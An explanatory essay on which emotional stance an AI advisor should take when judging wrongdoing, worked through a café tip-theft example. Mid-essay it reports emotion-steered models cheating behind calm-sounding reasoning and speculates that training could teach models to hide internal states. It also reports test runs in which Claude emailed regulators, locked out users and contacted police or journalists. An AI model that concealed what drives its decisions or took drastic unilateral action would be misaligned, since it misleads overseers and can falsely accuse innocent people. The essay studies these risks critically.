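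The research institute Forethought proposes in *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* that an AI advisor should disagree directly but without lecturing: "State your view, give your reason, and move on." The advisor should be more willing to disagree when the stakes are high and the principle is uncontroversial. It should usually still help with a plan it disagrees with, because the decision is the user's. Under these rules, an AI could tell the employee that humiliating the manager in front of customers is a bad idea and explain why, without lecturing them about forgiveness.

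### Is it deceptive to show indignation?

If an AI tells the employee that the theft makes it furious, but it feels nothing like fury, the statement looks like a lie told to comfort someone. Anthropic's rules seem to forbid this. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the company tells Claude not to tell even white lies, such as saying that you love a present you dislike. Pretending to share someone's anger is much the same kind of kindness. Anthropic wants honesty to work almost like an absolute rule, though the constitution doesn't make it one.

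The comparison is less simple for a system with functional emotions. If an internal pattern for anger is active while Claude reads about the theft, "this makes me angry" is not plainly false, though it may lead the employee to believe that Claude feels something. If the pattern is inactive, the sentence is misleading under any interpretation. The employee can't tell which is the case, and Claude may not be able to either. Sofroniew and colleagues warn against taking models' reports about their emotions at face value.

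"Keeping those tips was outrageous" avoids most of the problem because it is a claim about the theft and can be true whatever is happening inside the system. It still suggests that the speaker is indignant, but a user who later learned that the AI felt nothing would have less reason to feel deceived than if it had said its blood was boiling.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, takes a stricter position. He wants companies to build only AI that doesn't claim to have experiences, feelings or emotions, Jackson reports in *Microsoft AI CEO Warns That Treating Models as Conscious Is ‘Dangerous’*. He is particularly worried about systems that trigger people's empathy by claiming to suffer. He has also criticised Anthropic for speculating about consciousness in the constitution. eWeek's *Microsoft CEO Claude Consciousness Speculation ‘Dangerous’* notes that Microsoft competes with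 Anthropic, but adds that language that makes a system seem more humanlike can make safety problems harder to spot.

An AI that claims to be angry about the tips isn't asking for sympathy, so Suleyman's worry about suffering doesn't apply directly. But the employee may conclude that the AI cares about them and is on their side, and trust its advice for that reason. This would be a mistake even if the advice were good.

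### Do an AI's angry words give anyone a reason to act?

In *Reasons to Respond to AI Emotional Expressions*, Díaz and Blatter argue that whether an emotional expression is genuine matters less than people think. An expression conveys both a state of the person showing it and an appeal to whoever sees it. By showing anger, for example, a person tells others to back off or stop what they are doing. Their argument goes against the obvious view that people should respond to the appeal only if the emotion is real.

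Díaz and Blatter reject this view with two examples. A child who throws a tantrum because a parent won't serve sweets for dinner is really angry, but the parent has no good reason to give in. Someone who shouts threateningly without being angry may still be about to attack, so backing away is sensible. Whatever reliably accompanies the expression gives people a reason to respond. They consider four possibilities: a tendency to act, an evaluation of the situation, a feeling, and an underlying desire or need.

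For an AI advisor, the evaluation is the most relevant. Díaz and Blatter imagine a "morally-trained" version of the voice assistant Alexa that gets angry at a remark. If its training had taught it well how people judge such remarks, its anger would be a reason to reconsider making them. The anger would work much like a car's warning light, which drivers take seriously without believing that the car feels anything.

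The argument works only if the AI's anger depends on the wrong done. If an AI became indignant about every grievance because users enjoy having someone on their side, its indignation would not indicate whether a wrong had occurred. The AI would also have to be less indignant about the theft of a few coins than about the theft of a year's tips. If it can convey the same evaluation by writing "this is serious", expressing anger needs some further justification.

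Díaz and Blatter's examples also involve anger directed at the person who sees that anger. Expressing indignation to an employee about an absent manager is a different appeal, something like "join me in condemning this" or "do something about it". The employee would need to know that the theft is serious and that acting on it is wise, but a reliable evaluation of the theft supports only the first.

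Díaz and Blatter still accept that an expression that isn't genuine communicates something false about whoever shows it, although they don't think it is necessarily malicious. They also worry that developers could use realistic expressions to manipulate people. An AI's anger could therefore give the employee a good reason to take the theft seriously but also a false belief about the AI.

They doubt reasons based on an AI's feelings, because they think there may be no fact of the matter about whether such a system is conscious. They see more of a case for responding to an AI whose anger reflects a goal resembling a basic need, such as staying in existence, but they know of no AI with such goals. Developers might be tempted to create one to make it more realistic, though an AI doesn't need such a goal to advise the employee. If they did create one, people would have moral reasons to consider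 its interests and could no longer treat it simply as a tool.

### Is it deceptive to stay calm?

A calm reply could also mislead, by hiding the model's internal state. When researchers steered Claude towards desperation, it could cheat while its reasoning still read as composed. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that it is better for a system to show such states than to learn to hide them. They argue that training a model to suppress emotional expression might leave the internal patterns in place and teach the model to mask them, which they consider a form of learned deception that could spread to other behaviour.

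If a developer marks down every reply that sounds angry, the model can improve its score by becoming less angry or by writing calmly while anger still influences its verdict. Someone who grades only the words can't tell the difference and rewards both. A model that learns to hide its anger may then also hide what drives its decisions about matters more important than tone.

This worry is reasonable, but the effect hasn't yet been established. The steering experiment doesn't show that training a model to speak calmly separates its words from its internal state, because the researchers added the desperation themselves. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, one with a penalty for angry language and one without, and comparing how active the anger pattern is in each and how much it affects their verdicts.

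Even if the worry is justified, calm is less deceptive than indignation in a single reply, because "I am furious" describes the speaker and a calm sentence about the tip ledger doesn't. A frightened nurse who speaks calmly to a violent patient isn't lying about being afraid. Calm becomes deceptive if the AI denies being influenced when it has been, or if its developer advertises the calm tone as proof of impartiality.

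The employee mostly needs to know whether anger affected the recommendation, and angry words are a poor guide to that. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that developers monitor emotion patterns during training and use, as an early warning that a model is about to behave badly. They also suggest including more examples of healthy emotional regulation in the text models first learn from, which could change the patterns as well as the words. Either approach would address part of the concealment problem without having the AI tell the employee that it is angry, so Anthropic could accept much of Suleyman's worry without training Claude to hide anything.

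### When a model acts on its verdict

Many AI systems can now send emails, edit files and move money. If the café's owner uses one to keep the books, it could notice the missing tips and report the manager to the police before anyone asks for its opinion.

Anthropic described this kind of behaviour in May 2025 in its system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on how the model performed in tests. In one test, Claude worked for a fictional drug company and was told to act boldly in service of its values. When it found apparent evidence that the company had falsified clinical trial data, it emailed regulators. Given similar instructions and enough access, the model would sometimes lock users out of their systems or send evidence to journalists and the police.

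The behaviour became widely known after Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, mentioned it on social media. Bowman deleted the post when people took it to describe a new feature, and explained that the behaviour appeared only in tests with unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions. In the system card, Anthropic said such intervention might be appropriate in principle but warned that it could go wrong if a user gave the model incomplete or misleading information. Anthropic also noted that earlier models had done the same, though less readily.

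The tests don't show that anything like outrage caused the reports, since the instruction to act boldly is a simpler explanation. But in the later steering experiment, Claude told a whole company about an executive's affair when steered strongly toward anger. Anger could plausibly also make an agent quicker to expose a wrongdoer.

Both companies have since written rules about this. In the constitution, Anthropic accepts that it could in principle be right for Claude to report severe misconduct to outsiders without permission, once it had tried everything else. But for now it tells Claude to treat this as essentially ruled out. Anthropic says that Claude's judgment isn't yet good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that society hasn't set up ways to handle reports from an AI. It admits that an exemplary human professional might sometimes act differently. Claude can still raise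 concerns with the people it works for, or refuse to continue.

OpenAI doesn't present its rule as temporary. In September 2025, the company added a section called "No other objectives" to the Model Spec, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The section forbids the model to pursue certain goals for their own sake, including enforcing law or morality, for instance through whistleblowing. Under the same update, agents must act only within a scope that the user has agreed to, and must avoid or disclose irreversible actions. Mowshowitz compared the October 2026 version with the previous one and found the rules about whose instructions take priority fundamentally unchanged.

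OpenAI did give users more control over agents in one respect, by moving the rule about controlling side effects to a level at which users can override it. Mowshowitz regretted this, although the answer he got from Claude Opus was that the change made no practical difference. OpenAI also now tells GPT to treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation or a test. Without this instruction, an agent that assumed the café was fictional might send a real email to the police.

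### Why mistakes cost more

When an AI gives the employee a mistaken verdict, the employee can still catch it, because they may know that the payroll software broke down in March or that the manager used the money to pay a sick colleague. If the AI contacts the police itself, nobody who knows these things can mention them first. The owner can ignore bad advice but can't take back an accusation once the AI has sent it. The manager may lose their job and remain under suspicion even after an investigation finds nothing.

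Even an accurate system would make many false accusations if it checked enough people. Suppose agents review the tip ledgers of 100,000 cafés, and a manager is stealing in 1 in 100 of them. The agents flag 95% of the thefts and 1% of the honest cafés. They would flag 950 thieves and 990 honest managers, so more than half of their reports would be false. If each agent first asked the owner about the shortfall, an invoice or a phone call could clear many of the 990 honest managers.

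A human bookkeeper who jumps to conclusions harms the clients of one firm, but copies of a single model can make the same error in thousands of businesses at once. People can also exploit this tendency. OpenAI's new Model Spec lists manipulation by third parties as a risk. Someone with a grudge against the manager could forge a few ledger entries to get the agent to act against the manager.

Anger would make this worse in the cases where a model is most likely to be wrong. Angry people seem most inclined to see extra intent when the evidence is ambiguous, as it is with an unexplained shortfall. If anger raised the false alarm rate in the example from 1% to 2%, the number of honest managers accused would double to 1,980, while at most 50 more thieves could be caught.

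Forbidding uninvited reports also prevents some accusations that would have been true. Telling the owner about a shortfall works well if the owner is honest, but it only warns the thief if the owner is the one taking the tips. An agent following either company's rules could refuse to falsify the ledger, but the staff would still have to discover the theft for themselves.

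## Which emotional profile could an AI advisor have?

An AI advisor's emotional profile is its settled way of registering, weighing and showing emotion when it judges wrongdoing. Developers' rules limit what the advisor may do about a wrong, but leave a lot of room for different profiles. The advisor could be dispassionate or indignant, mirror the user's anger, express measured disapproval, or change its manner with its role.

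Suppose the café employee sends each kind of advisor the same message. The tip ledger is about £4,000 short over the past year, the manager was in charge of the money, and nobody has asked the manager about it yet. The employee writes that the manager has "bled us dry" and asks how bad this is and what should happen. The sample replies below are invented.

An advisor with any of these profiles could recommend penalties that are too harsh or too lenient on average (level), that differ too much or too little between minor and grave wrongs (slope), or that vary too much for the same wrong (scatter). No published study appears to compare all five profiles, so the errors suggested here are inferences from experiments on narrower questions.

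### Dispassionate

> *Illustration:* "The ledger is about £4,000 short over twelve months. Keeping tips meant for staff is serious misconduct and may be unlawful. The records don't show who took the money or why. If an investigation confirms deliberate theft, the penalty could range from a final warning to dismissal, plus repayment."

This is close to the software advisor that Giubilini and Savulescu propose. It is attractive because people can check it. The owner or the manager could dispute any fact, norm or penalty in the reply without working out how much of the reply is anger. The advisor also can't mislead the employee about feelings it never mentions.

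A ban on emotional language controls only what an AI advisor says. Anger might still lead it to recommend a harsher penalty without anyone noticing, much as adding desperation could make Claude cheat while its reasoning stayed calm.

The models in *Outraged AI* punished less when nobody asked them about feelings, so leaving emotion out may help keep the overall level of punishment down. Punishment could still vary too little with the seriousness of the offence if the advisor applies a rule such as "theft means dismissal" to both a few coins and £4,000.

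An advisor without anger would also still judge inconsistently. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models judge 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole", then judge versions that another model had rewritten without changing the underlying conflict. Retelling a post in the third person changed 27% of verdicts. So two employees who describe the same theft differently could get different answers from such an advisor.

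### Indignant

An outraged advisor might say, "This is disgraceful, and it makes me furious. For a year, your manager stole from people who could least afford it. Your manager should be sacked and reported to the police."

Srinivasan argues that anger is a way of communicating injustice as well as appreciating it. People who express anger publicly mark something as wrong and call on others to see it that way. An indignant reply might make the employee feel that someone else takes the theft seriously, which a list of penalties may not. It might also get through to an owner who thinks of missing tips as a bookkeeping problem.

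One objection to an AI advisor that expresses fury is that the fury may be fake. Bhat and Long argue in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth* that conversational AI spreads "affective misinformation" because it seems to understand people but doesn't. They say design features such as an affirming tone create an illusion of care.

The sample reply also treats a shortfall as a proven theft, which is a worse fault for the manager. An indignant advisor could avoid this, but anger seems to make people more likely to see intent in ambiguous evidence, and it is hard to write indignantly about a theft while leaving open whether it happened.

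An angry AI advisor would probably recommend too much punishment, since steering models towards anger tended to make their recommendations harsher. How closely its recommendations matched the severity of the wrong would depend on whether it was much less outraged by a few stolen coins than by a year's stolen tips. Punishments might vary less between cafés if thousands of people consulted the same angry system, but its excessive harshness would then affect all of them.

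*Outraged AI* proposes keeping emotion but combining it with context-sensitive reasoning. Future training could attach explicit consequences to models' choices so that models learn to weigh costs. It could also replace all-or-nothing rules with norms weighted by the severity of the violation, and make models balance several objectives. Models might also learn from social feedback, as children do.

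These suggestions are untested. Weighting norms by severity would address the slope directly, but it would also work in a dispassionate advisor, so it is unclear what the emotion would add. The comparison with child development is also loose, because it is based on four models that differ in much more than age.

### Mirroring

> *Illustration, to the furious employee:* "You have every right to be livid. They lied to your faces for a whole year! Make sure nobody in this town ever hires them again."
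>
> *Illustration, to a coworker who reports the same facts calmly:* "That's an awkward thing to find. You could bring it up at the next staff meeting."

A mirroring advisor doesn't tell victims how they ought to feel, and people who are upset often want others to share their feelings. The chatbot experiment reported in UCLA Anderson Review gives mirroring only limited support, because the chatbot that calmed people expressed understanding and concern without matching their anger.

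The main problem, as the two replies show, is that what happens to the manager depends on who asks, so scatter is built into the design. The level would probably be too high on average, because angry people have more reason to ask, and the slope would follow users' anger instead of the seriousness of the wrong. Staff who were too frightened or resigned to be angry would get the weakest support, a failing that Adam Smith meant his impartial spectator to correct.

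Claude doesn't seem to mirror people's emotions by default. Sofroniew and colleagues gave it eight messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one a good reply would show, such as a complaint about a useless answer. The emotion patterns at the end of the user's message were only weakly correlated with those just before Claude's reply (0.11), and the "loving" pattern rose before every reply. The researchers chose the messages for this mismatch, which partly explains the low correlation. Developers could still accidentally train a model to mirror users if they reward the replies that users like best.

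### Measured disapproval

> *Illustration:* "If your manager knowingly kept those tips, that was a serious wrong, and I can see why you're furious. That £4,000 belonged to the people who earned it. Before deciding on a penalty, the owner should check the payroll records and ask the manager to explain the shortfall. If it was deliberate, I'd expect full repayment and probably dismissal, but repayment and better checks would be enough for a software error."

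An AI advisor could condemn a wrong act plainly and recognise the anger at it without letting that anger set the penalty. *Designed in the Wrong Way*, by valethrum, quotes a similar suggestion from Sofroniew and colleagues that training should encourage honest pushback delivered with warmth, "the emotional profile of a trusted advisor".

valethrum doubts that current models can manage this, because the training that suppresses sycophancy also seems to suppress warmth. As evidence, the essay describes an emotion pattern that was strongly active while a model validated a user's experience and less active while it gently pushed back. But that reply contained both validation and pushback, so the example shows a tension between them, not that a model has to choose.

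An advisor with this profile could work through five steps:

1. State the wrong and who was harmed: staff lost about £4,000 that customers had left for them.
2. Check intent and missing facts: who could take the money, where it went, and what the manager says about it.
3. Compare the case with milder and graver ones, such as pocketing a few coins, or taking the same amount and forging records to frame a coworker.
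4. Only then propose a response.
5. Remove the angry wording from the employee's message and see whether the answer changes.

Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and some steps have much better support than others. Comparison has the most direct evidence, because it helped people distinguish mild cases from serious ones in the study by Sunstein and colleagues. It might help language models too, but that is conjecture. A fixed set of comparison cases might also make the advice more consistent, by giving the advisor a reference point that jurors lack. But if the penalties in that set were too harsh, everyone would get advice that was too harsh.

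Removing angry wording from a case and judging it again is a sound way for an AI advisor to check whether the wording affected its answer. When Saim and Jiang added a negative emotion to claims about what people deserve, the gap between a model's ratings of reasonable and unreasonable claims narrowed in 30% to 58% of groups, depending on the model. Random variation would also narrow some gaps, so emotion may not explain all of the narrowing.

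The advisor should judge each version several times, because a difference between two single answers could be chance. The models in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study gave inconsistent verdicts in 4% to 13% of cases when asked exactly the same thing again. If the advisor recommends a suspension of 28 to 32 days for the furious message and 19 to 21 for the plain one, the wording probably made a difference. If both sets of answers range from 15 to 35 days, the advisor has no settled view for the wording to change.

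The plain version should also stay in the first person, since retelling a story in the third person can change the verdict by itself. It should keep distressing facts, so the advisor should cut "bled us dry" but keep the fact that a coworker fell behind on the rent. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which adds vivid descriptions of suffering to dilemmas, notes that the effect of these descriptions depends on which part of the dilemma they amplify. If the advisor gives two different answers, even a careful test can't show which is better.

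Psychologists have good evidence that intent affects blame, so the advisor has reason to check it. However, the advisor hears only one side. It can ask the employee questions, but the employee may not know what the manager would say. The advisor should at least be free to withhold judgment. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models a post without instructions, the models reached no verdict in 21% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the prompt required an explanation and then a verdict.

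The order of the steps is mostly conjecture. When models had to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, they put all the blame on one person in 67% of cases, compared with 71% when they gave the verdict first. Order can evidently matter, but this doesn't show that the verdicts given after an explanation were better. Naming the wrong first is also risky, because an advisor that has just written that the manager did wrong may then look for confirmation. The sample reply guards against this by starting with "if".

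Longer reasoning does not replace these checks, since reasoning models still changed 19% of their verdicts when the researchers changed how they asked. If the procedure works, it should reduce errors in level and slope. The most likely remaining error is leniency, because an advisor that can always think of another fact to check may never recommend anything, which would benefit a guilty manager.

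### Role-dependent

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* that how an AI should behave depends partly on the social role it fills. They imagine a lonely, depressed user with nobody to talk to, and a chatbot that replies that they will have to change the subject. This reply would look like a malfunction in a mental health service but might be a sensible limit for a maths tutor. Indignation could similarly suit one role and not another.

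| Role | Illustration of a reply | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Friend-like advisor | "What a rotten thing to find out. I'm on your side about the money, but don't message the manager tonight." | Level too high, because it hears only one side |
| Mediator between staff and manager | "The staff say £4,000 is missing. I'd like to hear the manager's account before we discuss repayment." | Slope too flat, if it seeks a compromise however grave the wrong |
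| Content moderator reviewing the employee's angry post | "The complaint about tips can stay up. The manager's home address has to come out." | Slope too flat, if it can only keep or remove whole posts |
| Court's assistant | "The charge is theft of £4,000 over a year. The defence disputes intent. These are the sentences in comparable cases." | Level copied from past sentences, including any that were unjust |

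The moderator is judging only what the employee has written, not the manager. A single profile for every system would not account for differences like this.

The same theft could seem more or less serious depending on which app an employee opens, which would add a new source of inconsistency. Developers could reduce it by varying the warmth of replies between apps while keeping the judgment of blame the same. That wouldn't work for every role, since a mediator may have good reason not to share its view of blame.

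Roles also overlap. Earp and colleagues describe relationships with AI as layered, because the company that provides the system shapes the interaction. The employee might confide in a friendly assistant even though the café's owner pays for it. If the assistant serves the employer, sounding like a friend would be worse than sounding openly official.

### Does calm advice take sides?

Critics argue that a preference for calm favours people who have little to be angry about. Monrad (2024) asked ChatGPT when anger is appropriate and how to express it. Almost all the answers treated the passion in anger as a problem. They described appropriate anger as calm, private talk, and their suggestions for managing anger included deep breathing, humour, meditation and therapy.

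ChatGPT advised people who were angry at work to be constructive, avoid venting to colleagues and consider their careers. If the anger persisted, it recommended involving human resources or a mental health professional. It did not mention workers' rights, unions or collective protest. Monrad concludes that such advice turns anger into a private matter and may help preserve the status quo.

The advice not to vent to colleagues could harm the café staff, who may discover the scale of the theft only by comparing what each of them is owed. But Monrad asked about anger in general, and ChatGPT might have mentioned unions if asked about stolen wages. The answers also came from a system that is now at least two years old.

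Much of this complaint is about the content of an AI's advice rather than its tone. An AI could calmly suggest that the staff meet, write down what each of them is missing and ask a union how to claim it. The manager would probably find that more threatening than a furious message from one employee.

Srinivasan raises an objection that better content doesn't fully answer. Telling victims that anger will only make things worse suggests that it is their job to fix the problem. It also treats other people's bad reactions to anger as fixed, when they could react differently. An AI that tells the employee to stay calm so that the owner will listen takes for granted that the owner ignores angry staff. If the owner also asks for advice, the AI could say that a furious employee may well be right and should be heard.

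Even an advisor that acknowledges anger can be guilty of this if it does so only to move the person along. Roux similarly argues that Nussbaum's advice to move to Transition-Anger as soon as possible is itself an affective injustice. The measured reply to the employee is open to this criticism because it addresses the anger in half a sentence and then turns to the payroll records.

Srinivasan is also troubled by the opposite advice, "nurse your anger", because it can show too little care for the person who is suffering and risks using them for a political cause. She thinks there is some truth in both slogans, although nobody can follow both at once. An indignant or mirroring AI would in effect be telling the employee to nurse their anger, and the employee would be the one to lose shifts for acting on it.

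A model can also take sides by holding a person's manner against them. In *AI and racism*, Appignani and Sanchez accuse Microsoft's Bing chatbot of policing the tone of users who discuss racism. They held the conversations and interpreted the results themselves, so their study is evidence that this can happen, but not of how often. In a larger experiment, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that adding a line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" made models slightly more likely to blame the person telling the story. Saim and Jiang found that anger can make a fair claim look less acceptable. These last two findings suggest that an employee who is angry and sure of being right could be at a disadvantage even if the model's reply is polite.

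But letting anger raise the penalty would not reliably help the powerless. The owner, who can dismiss people, might be just as furious with a barista over £20 missing from the till. An advisor that gave weight to anger itself would favour whoever was angriest, including people with the power to act on their anger.

### Should the employee ask an AI at all?

All five profiles assume that it is reasonable to ask an AI for moral advice. Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* questions this. It acknowledges a study in which people rated language models' answers to moral quandaries as more trustworthy than those of a *New York Times* ethics columnist. But people don't always recognise good advice. In experiments with a word game, people advised by top scorers did no better than those advised by low scorers.

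The article also points out that models can give contradictory moral advice when a question is reworded, and that the advice influences people more than they realise. These are good reasons for caution, but friends are inconsistent and persuasive too. A friend who hates the manager could be a worse judge of the theft than any of the five advisors.

The article's point about human connection is harder to answer. People who tell someone about a moral problem often want closeness more than instruction, and Scientific American recommends asking a friend as well as the AI. The café employee also has a practical reason to talk to a coworker, who may have lost tips too and be willing to go with the employee to see the owner.

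Moral language can make a solution harder to reach. According to the article, people who see an issue such as cigarette use in moral terms are less likely to support policies that reduce its harm while still allowing it. If that applies to stolen tips, an advisor that dwells on how wrong the theft was, even calmly, might lead the employee to reject a repayment plan that would return the money within a month but let the manager keep the job.
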